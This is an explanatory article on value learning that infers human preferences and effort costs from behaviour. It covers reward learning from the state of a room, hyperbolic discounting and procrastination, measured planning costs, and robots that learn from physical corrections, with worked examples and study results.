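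Observers can also go wrong by considering only costs and rewards. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that we may judge someone harshly for failing to help when the person wanted to help but planned badly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a program that inferred an agent's false beliefs and biases along with its preferences, and compares the program's conclusions with those of human observers. A few actions often fitted several explanations, and the program could reproduce the range of explanations people gave. If Nora walks past the package in the mud, for example, she may not have seen it.

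### Inferring preferences from the state of a room

A household robot often arrives after the person has finished acting. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents a way for the robot to infer preferences from a single view of the room. Robohub's example of the unbroken vase illustrates the same principle.

The method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), starts with a possible set of feature weights θ for the occupant, Alice. It uses the Boltzmann model to work out what she might have done over the previous T steps, then adds up the probabilities of all the histories that would leave the room as the robot finds it:

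P(room | θ) = the sum of P(history | θ) over all histories that end in this room

The method then adjusts θ to make the room as probable as possible, while a prior keeps the weights from becoming extreme.

Suppose two equally short routes lead to Alice's door, and a vase stands on one of them. If she didn't care about the vase, she would knock it over on half of her trips, whereas if she did care, she would always take the other route. An intact vase after ten trips therefore favours the explanation that she cares by 1,024 to 1. If the vase stood in a corner where a careless person would break it on only 1% of trips, an intact vase after ten trips would favour that explanation by only 1.1 to 1.

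Shah and colleagues tested the method in small simulated rooms, where the robot's instructions usually left out something Alice cared about. They compared it with a robot that only followed instructions and with two that also avoided side effects. One penalised any change to the room, and the other penalised actions that made other states harder to reach.

| Test | Instructions only | Penalty for changes | Penalty for lost options | RLSP |
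|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a door without breaking a vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Avoid breaking a moving toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Pick apples without being told to | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Replace a train's battery when told to keep it running | succeeds | depends on the penalty | depends on the penalty | succeeds |
| Replace the battery without being told to | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
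| Avoid a vase far from Alice's usual route | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

The robot that penalised changes broke the moving train to keep it in one place. RLSP accounted for the train moving by itself and did not treat its position as evidence of what Alice wanted. In the apple test, RLSP inferred from two apples in a basket that she wanted apples picked, and the robot kept picking them.

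RLSP failed with the distant vase because Alice would hardly ever have gone near it, so the robot could infer little about her wishes from finding it intact. RLSP succeeded when the robot did not know where she had started, because the robot then also considered routes on which she could have broken the vase. These tests show that the idea can work, but only in tiny worlds where the researchers gave the robot the right features and a complete model of how the room changes. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extended the method to simulated moving bodies, such as a one-legged hopper, and learned the features and a backwards model of the physics from data. It did not test whether a robot can distinguish work that a person does not want done from work that the person finds tiring.

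### Jobs left undone because they were too much work

The rewards in RLSP depend on the state of the room and not on Alice's actions, so the method has no term for physical effort. It accounts for time to some extent, because Alice has a limited number of steps and those she uses on one job are not available for another. But it treats two jobs that take equally long as equally easy, even if one requires more physical effort, such as moving a wardrobe.

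Suppose a cobweb hangs high above Alice's stairs. Removing it would be worth 5 units to her, but carrying the ladder upstairs and climbing it would take 8 units of effort, so she leaves it. A learner without an effort term makes the same mistake as with Pavel's train and infers that she doesn't mind the cobweb or perhaps even likes it. The longer she has lived there, the stronger this inference becomes.

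Shah and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave RLSP the wrong value for T. If the method assumed that Alice had acted for 100 steps and had picked only two apples, it inferred that she did not care much about apples, because she could have picked many more. Overestimating T did not harm inferences about what to avoid, since a vase that survives longer is stronger evidence of care. The method is therefore more reliable for learning what a robot should leave intact than which jobs it should do.

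The robot would probably leave the cobweb alone. Shah and colleagues expect the inferred reward to be highest for the room as the robot found it, so a robot that followed this reward alone would tend to do nothing. If Alice tells it to clean, her instruction conflicts with the inferred reward. In Robohub's example, a robot that finds a messy room would not learn to value cleanliness from it, even if it had been told to clean. Shah and colleagues add the inferred reward to the instructed one with an adjustable weight, but say it might be better for the robot to ask Alice about the conflict.

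*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) provides one framework to which effort could be added. It treats the state of the room as Alice's choice from all possible states, with each state representing every history that could have led to it. A modeller could subtract an effort penalty for each action in these histories. However, the framework weights all the histories equally, including those in which Alice carries the ladder around the house before using it, so it would overestimate her effort.

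RLSP's model of Alice avoids this problem because it gives more weight to histories in which she acts sensibly. If the modeller adds the 8 units of effort to that model, leaving the cobweb is compatible with any cleaning value from 0 to 8, as with the package Nora left in the mud. The robot would no longer mistake the cobweb for something Alice wanted, but it would still not know whether to remove it. It could learn more from the cobwebs she can reach with a duster. If she has left those too, she probably doesn't mind cobwebs, but if she has removed them, she may well have left the one above the stairs only because she would need a ladder to reach it.

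## Mental effort: putting off tedious work and planning only a few steps ahead

Mental effort is harder to observe than the physical effort of carrying a heavy ladder, so a learner usually has to infer it from what people put off or don't bother to think about. Adding an effort term to the model is not always enough. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe a learner that knows exactly how unpleasant a task is but still misjudges how much the person wants it done.

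### Nine days to write a paper

In their example, another Alice has nine days to earn a reward R by finishing a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, which has a utility of −1, or relaxes, which has a utility of 0. One day's work finishes the task, and she receives the reward later, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. Alice relaxes for eight days and works on the ninth. The learner is given the utility of working and has to infer R.

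A fully rational Alice would work on day 1 if R is more than 1, because the work is then worth doing and waiting only adds to the penalty. She would never work if R is less than 1. So if she relaxes on day 1, a learner that assumes perfect rationality must infer that R is less than 1.

Steinhardt and Evans tried a model that allows for random errors, using the Boltzmann rule with an unknown β. After Alice had waited six days, this model assigned a very high probability to R being less than 1. When she finished on day 9, its average estimate of R returned almost to its starting value.

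A simplified calculation with β fixed at 10 shows why. If R is 2.6, working today is worth almost the same as working tomorrow, so the Boltzmann rule makes Alice about equally likely to work or wait on any day before the last. The probability that she waits six days in a row is then about 1 in 64. If R is 0.5, it is about 95%. Six idle days therefore favour R = 0.5 by about 61 to 1. But Alice would work on day 9 less than 1% of the time if R were 0.5, and almost certainly if R were 2.6. Once she finishes, the odds in favour of R = 0.5 fall to about 1.6 to 1.

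In Steinhardt and Evans's version, β is unknown, and the model eventually fits the whole sequence as very noisy behaviour, which reveals little about R. The correction also comes too late to be useful, because a helper relying on the model on day 6 would see no reason to remind Alice of the deadline.

### Hyperbolic discounting

The model went wrong because it assumed that Alice gives today's effort and a later reward their full weight. A constant discount factor would reduce the value of a reward by the same percentage for each extra day of delay, which is called exponential discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, a delay of d days multiplies the value by

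1/(1 + kd)

where k measures how impatient the person is. The first day of delay then reduces the value by a larger percentage than the thirtieth.

This can reverse a preference. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* gives the example of a choice between $100 and $110 a day later. The values below are for k = 1.

| Choice | Value of $100 | Value of $110 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 now or $110 tomorrow | 100/1 = 100 | 110/2 = 55 |
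| $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days | 100/31 = 3.23 | 110/32 = 3.44 |

A person offered $100 today or $110 later takes the $100, but prefers the $110 when both payments are pushed back a month. When the month is up, they change their mind and take the $100. Exponential discounting cannot produce this reversal, because the ratio between the two discounted values stays the same as the dates approach.

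Now suppose Alice has k = 1, finishing is worth 2.6 to her, and the reward arrives the day after she works. The table shows how she values her options on any day, ignoring the tiny penalty for delay.

| When Alice works | Effort | Reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | −1.00 | 1.30 | 0.30 |
| Tomorrow | −0.50 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| In two days | −0.33 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| In three days | −0.25 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

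She cares about the paper the whole time, but she keeps waiting because working tomorrow always looks better than working today. On day 9 the choice is between 0.30 and nothing, so she works.

This Alice is naive, meaning that each day she believes she will work tomorrow. Economists call a person who correctly predicts their own delays sophisticated. A sophisticated Alice would know on day 6 that if she waits, she will wait until day 9. Waiting until then is worth 0.27 to her and working at once is worth 0.30, so she would work on day 6. Knowing this, she would apply the same reasoning on day 3 and finish the paper then.

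Steinhardt and Evans's other model allows Alice to be either a noisy rational agent or a hyperbolic discounter, and infers R, the noise and the strength of discounting together. It never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring about the task. Both models included the correct value for the effort of working, but they reached different conclusions because they made different assumptions about how she weighs effort today against a reward later. This is a concrete example of the sensitivity to discounting that came up with Pavel's toys.

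### How much a late finish reveals

A learner that allows for discounting avoids the false confidence, but it still can't determine R. Under the assumptions in the table, a naive Alice leaves the work until the last day and then does it whenever R is between 1 + k and 1 + 2k. That range is 2 to 3 if k = 1, and 5 to 9 if k = 4. A learner that doesn't know k can conclude only that finishing is worth more than the work.

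Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a similar but more general result in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. When people discount hyperbolically, IRL usually cannot infer enough about the reward to identify the best policy.

More varied choices can help. Suppose Alice makes a binding decision now about whether to do a task in 30 days, with the reward arriving on day 31. She discounts the effort and the reward by almost the same factor, so if R is 2.6, she will accept up to about 2.5 units of work. The learner can therefore estimate R closely from the most work she accepts, even if it is unsure about k.

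Alice might also delay without being impatient. Suppose the work has a disutility of 1 for her on most days but only 0.2 on one day in ten, when she is in the mood. If finishing is worth 2, it makes sense to wait for such a day, because she can still do the work on day 9 if none comes. A perfectly patient Alice would then leave the paper until the last day about 43% of the time. The rule that a rational person works on day 1 or not at all holds only if the work is equally unpleasant every day.

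Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, show how serious this problem is. They use a simpler model of impatience, in which a person applies an extra discount to everything after today. In one example, two people have 30 days to pay a parking fine, and the trouble of paying varies from day to day. One is time-consistent, and the other multiplies all later costs and benefits by 0.8. With suitable distributions of this trouble, each has just over a 73% chance of paying on the last day if the fine is still unpaid, and their chances of paying on any given day differ by less than half a percentage point.

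Their main theorem covers people who are either fully naive or fully sophisticated. If the chance of finishing never falls as the deadline approaches, then for any level of impatience, some distribution of daily payoffs explains the behaviour. An analyst who assumes a particular distribution will get an estimate, but it may reflect the assumption. In another of their examples, the simulated person has no present bias, so the correct present-bias factor is 1. An analyst who knows the mean and variance of the daily payoffs but wrongly assumes a normal distribution gets about 0.82. Assuming an extreme-value distribution, which economists use to derive the Boltzmann rule, gives about 0.56.

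Heidhues and Strack suggest also asking people each day how much they would pay to keep the option of doing the task later. In the same example, five days of answers are too few to estimate present bias meaningfully, but twenty days are enough for a close estimate if the analyst already knows how the person discounts over the long run.

### What a helper should conclude about Alice

A helper that can do the tedious work itself should compare R with its own effort, as Pavel's robot should. Even if the helper wrongly concludes that R is less than 1, it can still decide to write the bibliography if that takes it almost no effort. The mistake matters more when only Alice can do the work and the helper has to decide whether to encourage her.

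A demonstrator's hard work can also mislead a learner. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time, but it would also predict that they would keep doing the task if a shortcut to the goal appeared. A helper using this model might even give them more boring tasks.

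It is also unclear which of Alice's preferences should count. A month ahead, she wants to finish the paper promptly, but each morning she would rather start tomorrow. Steinhardt and Evans discuss a harder case, a smoker called Bob who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed. Testing him in more situations might only confirm that he smokes, which would not show that he values smoking. They mention the proposal that a person's choices after careful reflection are a better guide to their values. For Alice, that would favour the decision she makes a month ahead, but the helper's designer would then be assuming that her considered judgment should count for more, rather than the learner inferring it from her behaviour.

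Human judges made a similar distinction in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, which showed 120 people the routes of someone who had previously chosen a vegetarian cafe. When the person headed for the cafe but stopped at a doughnut shop on the way, the judges rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation. Given three trips, two of which ended at the doughnut shop, the paper's model put the probability that the person really preferred the cafe at only 0.59, but a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts.

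### Paying to look ahead

Alice's reward was unknown and her effort cost was given. In *Measuring the costs of planning*, Felso, Jain and Lieder (2020) did the reverse. They gave people known rewards and inferred how costly they found planning. In *Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People's Subjective Planning Costs*, Felso (2024) developed the method further and tested it on several groups of people.

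In the task, participants guide a spider through a web. Each route passes through three locations, and each location adds or subtracts money. The amounts are hidden at first, but participants can pay $1 in game money to click on a location and reveal its amount. Once they start moving the spider, they can't reveal any more. They receive a real bonus of 1 cent for every $5 they earn in the game.

| Step | Possible amounts | Average benefit of revealing one location at the start |
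|---|---|---|
| First | −4, −2, 2, 4 | 1.5 |
| Second | −8, −4, 4, 8 | 3 |
| Third | −48, −24, 24, 48 | 18 |

The last column follows because every route is worth $0 on average before anyone clicks. If a third-step location holds $24 or $48, the participant takes that route, and if it holds a loss, the participant takes another. The average benefit is (24 + 48)/4 = $18, or $17 after the fee. Someone who sees no drawback to clicking except the fee should therefore start at the far end of the web.

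Many people don't do this. Felso's model explains their behaviour by adding up five possible costs of a click, each with its own weight:

- a depth cost, which is three times as high for a third-step location as for a first-step one
- an effort cost, which is the same for every click
- a distance cost for moving the mouse
- a cost for looking at a location before any that lead to it
- a cost for looking at a location before any that follow it.

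Suppose someone has a depth weight of 5 and no other costs besides the fee. Revealing a third-step location is still worthwhile, because 17 − 15 = 2. With a depth weight of 6, the result is −1 and no other first click is worthwhile either, so a person who never made mistakes would move the spider without planning. A depth cost alone would not lead this person to start with nearby locations, because a depth cost high enough to outweigh the advantage of looking far ahead would also make looking nearby not worthwhile. Short-sighted clicking must come from randomness or other costs.

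### How the inference runs

The observed actions are the clicks and the decision to stop clicking, and the situation is what the participant has learned so far. For each click, the model estimates how much the new information would improve the choice of route if the participant had to stop planning right afterwards. It then subtracts the costs and uses the Boltzmann rule to calculate how likely the participant was to make that click.

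Felso considered six values for each of the five weights and four levels of noise, or 31,104 combinations. For each combination, the method multiplies the probabilities of all the participant's clicks and decisions to stop. Because it treats all combinations as equally likely beforehand, the best estimate is the one that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. The method uses only the last 20 of 40 rounds, by which time most participants should have learned what amounts to expect.

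The inference is possible because the amounts are known. If a participant ignores a location that could hold $48, the learner can take the value of the money as given and attribute the omission to the effort of looking. The inference would be much harder from the routes alone, because people who never click earn nothing on average, and a single-reward model would infer that they don't care about money.

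### What the method found about individuals

In an experiment with 122 people, the model with all five costs fitted the group's behaviour better than any model with fewer, but it was rarely the best model for an individual. Models with one or two costs usually fitted individuals better. The one that best described the most people, about 23, contained only the distance cost, the physical effort of moving a mouse. This effort is difficult to separate from mental effort because the locations furthest in the future are also furthest from the starting point on the screen. Felso suggests rearranging the locations or letting people reveal them by voice.

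To test whether the method could detect a known penalty, Felso had 335 people do a version with a delay after every click. The delay had a fixed part and a part that increased with depth. One group, for example, waited 7 seconds after revealing a first-step location, 12 after a second-step one and 17 after a third-step one. Participants also did some rounds without delays, which showed how they normally planned.

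The delays reduced the average number of clicks per round from 3.6 to 1.7. The method classified the depth-dependent part of each person's delay as high or low with a balanced accuracy of 70%, where guessing would give 50%. For the fixed part, the accuracy was only 51%. The number of clicks did not depend reliably on the size of the fixed part, so the experiment may not have created the differences the method was supposed to detect.

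Even the 70% figure is indirect evidence about mental effort, because Felso added waiting time rather than harder thinking. The exoskeleton experiment suggests that people dislike waiting for its own sake. Felso's result shows that the method can detect an extra burden on looking ahead, whatever its source.

A larger study compared the costs inferred for 710 people with their answers to questionnaires about planning, future orientation, anxiety and other traits. Adding the costs to age, gender and a test of cognitive ability did not significantly improve predictions of those answers. The study was large enough to detect a fairly small effect, so the costs probably aren't a good measure of how people plan in daily life. They may also vary from day to day, which Felso did not test.

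Older participants appeared to have slightly higher depth costs. The relationship was no longer significant when Felso excluded 41 people who always explored the web from the start outwards. Some of them may have thought they had to click in the order the spider moves. If so, the method wrongly treated a misunderstanding as a mental cost, much as the model without discounting treated Alice's delay as indifference.

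### Costly planning or impatience

Relying on the known amounts in the web also tacitly assumes that $24 on the third step matters as much to people as $24 on the first. Someone who ignores distant locations may find them hard to think about, or may care less about the amounts there. Felso tested this by adding discounting and a diminishing value of money to the model. The larger model fitted the clicks better, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. But when Felso simulated people with the fitted values, the number of third-step locations they revealed had a correlation of only 0.23 with the number real participants revealed, compared with 0.59 for the model with costs alone. Felso kept the simpler model, but the comparison doesn't rule out impatience.

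The two explanations can lead to the same formula. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) considers perfectly patient people who can forecast future outcomes only roughly, and who sensibly give less weight to less reliable forecasts. If the variance of the forecasting error grows in proportion to the delay t, that weight is 1/(1 + αt), where α reflects how quickly forecasts get worse. This has the same form as hyperbolic discounting.

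A helper should respond differently to procrastination and short-sighted planning. Someone who can't foresee the benefits of a task needs better information about them. A sophisticated procrastinator already knows the benefits and may welcome an earlier deadline. A naive procrastinator might need the deadline just as much but see no reason to accept it, so refusing a deadline is not good evidence that someone can't foresee the task's benefits.

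| | Alice's paper | The spider's web |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | The cost of a day's work | The money at each location |
| Inferred | The reward for finishing, the noise and the discounting | Five costs of planning and the noise |
| Likely mistake | Treating delay as indifference | Treating impatience or confusion as a planning cost |
| What a helper should conclude | She may want the paper finished, even after eight idle days | The person wants the money, however little they plan |

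A helper that could inspect the whole web without effort should therefore choose the most profitable route instead of ignoring distant locations as the participant did.

### Newer work on mental limits

Several recent projects also make the inference easier by fixing the goal. *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* (2026) assumes a known task and infers individual effort parameters from people's choices and how their responses develop over time. Timing can add information because two people may choose the same option after very different amounts of thought.

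*More Than Irrational* (2025) studies users with limited memory. In its test, an AI assistant knew where a simulated user was trying to go but not how quickly the user forgot. It learned to give more hints to users who forgot more and to leave those with good memories mostly alone. An assistant that didn't know the destination could easily mistake a forgetful user's wandering for a lack of interest in getting there. The test doesn't show how well the method would work with real people, whose forgetting may not follow the model.

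Inferring the goal and the mental cost together is more ambitious. Rawat and Rust describe an approach from economics that uses people's choices to estimate both their rewards and their cost of acquiring information. If it works outside carefully designed settings, a helper, unlike Felso, would not need to know the rewards in advance. But the choices would have to vary enough to separate rewards from costs, as they did when Pavel got his trolley.

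Telling an assistant what you want takes mental effort too. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) argues that a user's response to a suggestion depends on what the user can reliably evaluate at that moment, and that an assistant should infer this as well as what the user wants. Suppose an assistant offers Alice a detailed outline for her paper and she turns it down after a few seconds. She may dislike the outline, or she may have found it too much work to read. A shorter proposal would help the assistant find out which.

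## Pushing a robot arm: a reward with human effort subtracted

A robot arm with force sensors can measure how hard a person pushes it, whereas an assistant can't measure how hard Alice found an outline to read. Suppose a robot is carrying Lena's coffee mug from a cabinet to the table, so high that the mug would break if it slipped, and Lena pushes the arm down. If the robot treats her push as a disturbance, as many robots do, the arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path when she lets go, so she has to keep pushing until the mug reaches the table.

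*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the robot should treat a person's push as evidence of what she wants and change the rest of its path. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) extended the method and tested it further. Both papers start from a reward with the person's effort subtracted, but the effort term disappears before the robot learns from the push.

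### A reward with two terms

The reward at each moment is

r = θ·φ − λ‖u_h‖²

The features φ describe aspects of the task, such as how close the mug is to the table and how upright it is, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Lena knows the feature weights θ, and the robot has to learn them. The vector u_h lists the turning forces her push produces at the arm's joints, and ‖u_h‖² is the sum of their squares. As before, λ is the effort weight.

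Because the formula squares the force, pushing twice as hard counts as four times the effort, which agrees with the reaching experiment by Morel and colleagues. But the formula measures the force that reaches the robot arm, not how it feels to produce it. If Lena has a sore shoulder, the same push bothers her more, and only a higher λ could account for that.

In a footnote, Losey and colleagues acknowledge that effort could have been another feature in φ, with λ as its weight. They write it as a separate term to emphasise that the robot should not rely on human guidance. The two versions are equivalent as long as λ is not learned.

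### From a push to a new path

The researchers model Lena's push with the Boltzmann model, fixing β at 1. (Some of them later estimated β from how much of a person's force seemed wasted.) In this model, the value of a push is the long-run value of what the push and the robot's own action achieve together, assuming the robot acts optimally from the next moment on. Calculating this exactly would take too long for an arm that has to respond within about a second, so the researchers simplify the calculation.

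The robot keeps a single best estimate of the weights, θ̂, and plans the path ξ_r that scores highest under it. The score of a path is θ̂·Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) holds the total of each feature along the path. When Lena pushes, the robot estimates her intended path, ξ_h, by bending its own:

ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U_h

U_h contains her push at the moment she makes it and zeros at all other moments. The number μ sets how far a given force bends the path, and the matrix A⁻¹ spreads the bend over the neighbouring points. Without that spreading, only one point of the path would jump towards the table.

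The robot then models the intended path instead of the push itself:

P(ξ_h | ξ_r, θ) ∝ exp(θ·Φ(ξ_h) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

The squared distance between the two paths has replaced the squared force, because a harder push bends the path further. From this model the researchers derive a simple learning rule:

new θ̂ = θ̂ + α(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

Any feature with a higher total along the intended path gains weight, and α sets how much. Suppose α is 0.1 and Lena's push lowers the mug but also tilts it a little.

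| | Closeness to the table | Uprightness of the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Total along the robot's path | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Total along the intended path | 5.0 | 8.5 |
| Difference | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Weight before the push | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Weight after the push | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The robot plans a new path with the new weights and repeats the calculation at every moment of contact. Because it has learned a weight, not just a change to one path, it will also keep the mug low over a second table further on.

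Lena tilted the mug by accident, but the rule treated the tilt as intentional. A variant called one-at-a-time learning updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. It would raise the table weight to 0.30 and leave the other weight at 0.50.

If the robot also learned the weight on effort with this rule, it would eventually infer, wrongly, that Lena enjoys pushing. The intended path includes her push and the robot's own path does not, so the total for effort would always be higher along the intended path. Each push would therefore raise the weight on effort from −λ towards zero and eventually above it.

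### Why the effort penalty cancels

To turn the expression for P into a probability, the robot has to divide it by a normaliser, which adds up the same expression over every path Lena might have intended. Bajcsy, Losey and their colleagues use a standard approximation, Laplace's method, which in effect replaces the normaliser with the value of the robot's own path:

P(ξ_h | ξ_r, θ) ≈ exp(θ·Φ(ξ_h) − θ·Φ(ξ_r) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

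The robot looks for the θ that best explains the push. The effort penalty does not contain θ, so it is the same for every candidate. If the penalty for Lena's push is 1.5 and the weight on uprightness is held at 0.5, a table weight of 0.1 gives an exponent of −0.05 − 1.5 = −1.55, and a table weight of 0.9 gives 1.55 − 1.5 = 0.05. The ratio is e^1.6, or about 5 to 1, in favour of the higher weight. With a penalty of 6, the exponents are −6.05 and −4.45, and the ratio is still about 5 to 1.

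The higher the table weight, the better it fits the push, so only the robot's prior keeps the estimate from growing without limit. The prior is a bell curve around the initial weights, with variance α. The designer chooses α, and the size of the change in θ̂ depends on that choice. With α at 0.2, the same push would raise the table weight from 0.10 to 0.50.

The penalty cancels only because the approximation in effect assumes that the robot's path is already the best one under the θ being tested. But Lena pushes because the path is not the best one for her. A simpler case shows what the approximation leaves out. Suppose only the table matters, and moving the path down by a distance d adds d to its total. Lena gains θd from the move and loses λd² in effort, so her best push moves the path by d = θ/(2λ).

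| Effort weight λ | Table weight θ that makes d = 2 the best push |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 |

The same push therefore implies that the person cares four times as much about the table if pushing is four times as burdensome. In this simple case, an exact normaliser would subtract θ²/(4λ) from the exponent, so λ would affect the estimate of θ. Even then, a single push would determine only the ratio of θ to λ, as with Pavel's toys.

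### What a small push can show

If Lena gently pushes the arm down, the robot has good evidence that she wants the mug lower but poor evidence of how much she cares. She may have pushed gently because she minds only slightly, because the mug was only slightly too high, or because pushing is hard for her. She may also expect the robot to infer what she wants from a gentle push, as the Boltzmann model assumes.

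A hard push is ambiguous too. If Lena pushes until the mug is where she wants it, she needs more force to move a stiffer arm. The learning rule calculates the intended path from force, so it would infer that she wanted a bigger change.

Repeated pushes partly make up for this. If the mug is still too high after the first update, Lena can push again, and θ̂ keeps changing until she stops. The final weight then depends less on how hard she pushes at any one time than on when she is satisfied enough to leave the arm alone.

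But she may leave the arm alone before the mug is where she wants it. Suppose each centimetre of excess height bothers her by 0.5 units, and reaching for the arm again would take 1.5 units of effort. She will then put up with any error below 3 centimetres. The robot could lower the mug the rest of the way with almost no effort, just as Pavel's robot could shelve the train, but it has no evidence that she would like it to.

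### Explaining the person and instructing the robot

The effort penalty was meant to explain, as part of a model of Lena, why she gives the arm a brief push instead of dragging it along her ideal path. It was also meant to make the robot spare her work, by lowering the robot's reward for plans in which she has to hold the arm in place.

In the final algorithm, λ affects neither how the robot interprets a push nor how it plans. It cancels out of the update, as shown above. It doesn't affect planning because the robot plans as if it will know Lena's weights from the next moment on and then work alone, so it never expects a push that it could try to avoid. A programmer has to choose α, μ and the stiffness of the arm, but not λ. If the robot saves Lena effort, it does so because it has learned where she wants the mug.

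Neither job would make the robot avoid its own work, because the penalty applies to Lena's force. The robot's force is not penalized unless the designer includes it among the features. The single-reward model of Pavel, by contrast, did make the robot avoid work. A robot can safely keep a penalty on Lena's pushing in its own reward, for the same reason that Marta's climb still counts when she walks along with the robot. Designers can also add a separate penalty for the robot's work. Losey and colleagues describe a controller from 2016 that weighs the person's effort and the robot's effort separately.

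The researchers deliberately let the arm resist Lena, so she still has to make some effort. If it gave way completely, she could not feel where it would move on its own and would not know whether to push again.

### Simulated corrections

Losey and colleagues first tested the method in a two-dimensional simulation in which a point carried a cup of coffee and a simulated person guided it back whenever it strayed too far from the preferred path. To see how much the method's simplifications matter, they compared it with a slower one that keeps a probability for each possible weight.

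The comparison used normalised regret, a measure of the reward lost relative to the person's ideal path. When the simulated person followed the Boltzmann model, the fast method had a regret of 0.62 and the slow one 0.55. The researchers call this difference negligible compared with the gap between either method and a robot that learns nothing. However, the slow method chose between only two weights, 0 and 1, so the difference between the two methods might be larger in a harder problem.

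In another simulation, the person wanted the cup to go around a laptop. One robot only bent its path in response to each push, while another also updated its weights. The robot that updated its weights avoided the laptop after four corrections, and the person needed fewer corrections and less effort than with the other robot. (One sentence in the paper gives the result for effort the wrong way round, but the figure and the conclusion agree.)

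The last simulation compared one-at-a-time learning with the original rule, which updates all the weights at once. The simulated person wanted the cup closer to the table and did not care how close it came to their own body. Both rules worked equally well when this person pushed with perfect accuracy. The researchers then made the person clumsy, so that they tended to pull the cup towards themselves while lowering it. On average, the clumsy person corrected the robot at 5.24 time steps with the original rule and 3.56 with one-at-a-time learning. Many of the extra corrections undid what earlier pushes had accidentally taught the robot.

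### Trials with a real arm

The first user study, in the 2017 paper, involved ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds. They corrected a seven-joint arm that tilted a cup in one task, carried it too high above a table in another, and moved it over a laptop in the third. Each movement took 15 seconds.

Participants did every task twice with a robot that learned from their pushes and twice with one that sprang back to its original path. The researchers decided what the right behaviour was, showed it to the participants beforehand, and told them to achieve it with as little interaction as possible.

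On all three tasks, participants used less total force and spent less time pushing when the robot learned, and the robot came closer to the desired behaviour (all p < 0.0001). On a seven-point scale where a higher score meant less effort, participants gave the learning robot 5.10 and the other robot 1.25. They did not find the learning robot more predictable. One participant said the robot sometimes seemed to switch into another mode after a hard enough push.

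This is strong evidence that a robot can save people work by learning from their pushes. But the alternative was easy to beat, because it made participants keep holding the springy arm for as long as its path was wrong. The study also doesn't test the effort term, since the algorithm doesn't use λ and nobody estimated it. λ would have been hard to estimate anyway, because participants were told to interact as little as possible and may have pushed gently for that reason rather than because they disliked pushing.

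The second study, with twelve people, compared the two learning rules. In one task, only the robot's table weight was wrong, and in the other, its weight for the cup's angle was wrong too.

| | Only the table weight wrong | Both weights wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Updates in the wrong direction | fewer with one-at-a-time | fewer with one-at-a-time |
| Final behaviour for the cup's angle | better with one-at-a-time | better with one-at-a-time |
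| Final behaviour for height above the table | worse with one-at-a-time | better with one-at-a-time |
| Force and interaction time | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Participants also reported having to undo fewer mistakes with one-at-a-time learning, but they knew which version they were using, which may have influenced their answers. They taught the robot more accurately with one-at-a-time learning but did not push significantly less, despite the saving predicted by the simulation.

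Both studies used only two or three easily understood features. Losey and colleagues also acknowledge that preferences about timing would need a different way of inferring the intended path. If Lena pushed the arm forwards because her coffee was getting cold, the robot might change its route even though she wanted it to move faster.

### Several pushes as one plan

The learning rule treats every push as a separate event, which can badly mislead the robot when a person has to make corrections one by one. Suppose two robot arms are carrying a full grocery bag to the wrong end of a table, and Lena can push only one arm at a time. Her first push moves one arm in the right direction but also stretches the bag. A robot that learns from this push alone will infer that the bag's shape doesn't matter, even though she is about to move the other arm and restore that shape.

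*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) scores the whole sequence of pushes instead. For each candidate θ, the method adds up the rewards of the successive paths, giving recent ones more weight, and subtracts the squared force of all the pushes. It then compares this score with the highest score the same number of pushes could have achieved under that θ.

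The best sequence depends on how reward trades off against effort, so the effort weight no longer cancels. In the one-feature example above, the highest score for a single push is θ²/(4λ), the term that the earlier approximation left out. The table shows how the method would evaluate a push of d = 2 when λ = 0.5.

| Candidate θ | Score of the actual push | Best possible score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
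| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 |

A weight of 2 explains the push best, since someone with a weight of 4 would have pushed harder and someone with a weight of 1 less hard. The size of the push is evidence of how much the person cares only because the researchers chose the effort weight in advance. If that effort weight is off by some factor, the estimate of θ will be off by the same factor.

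Li and colleagues tested the method with nine people who pushed two real arms carrying a grocery bag. The robot had to identify the right reward from three candidates. It succeeded 82% of the time with the new method, 53% when it considered only the final path, and 31% when it treated the pushes as independent, which is no better than guessing. Most of the improvement probably came from considering the pushes together, but the researchers did not test a version without the effort penalty, so its contribution is unknown.

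### When people don't push

The squared penalty cannot explain why people sometimes leave a robot's mistake alone. A very light push takes almost no effort under the formula, so Lena should respond to the smallest error with at least a tiny push. If she does nothing, the intended path is the same as the robot's, and the 2017 rule leaves the weights unchanged.

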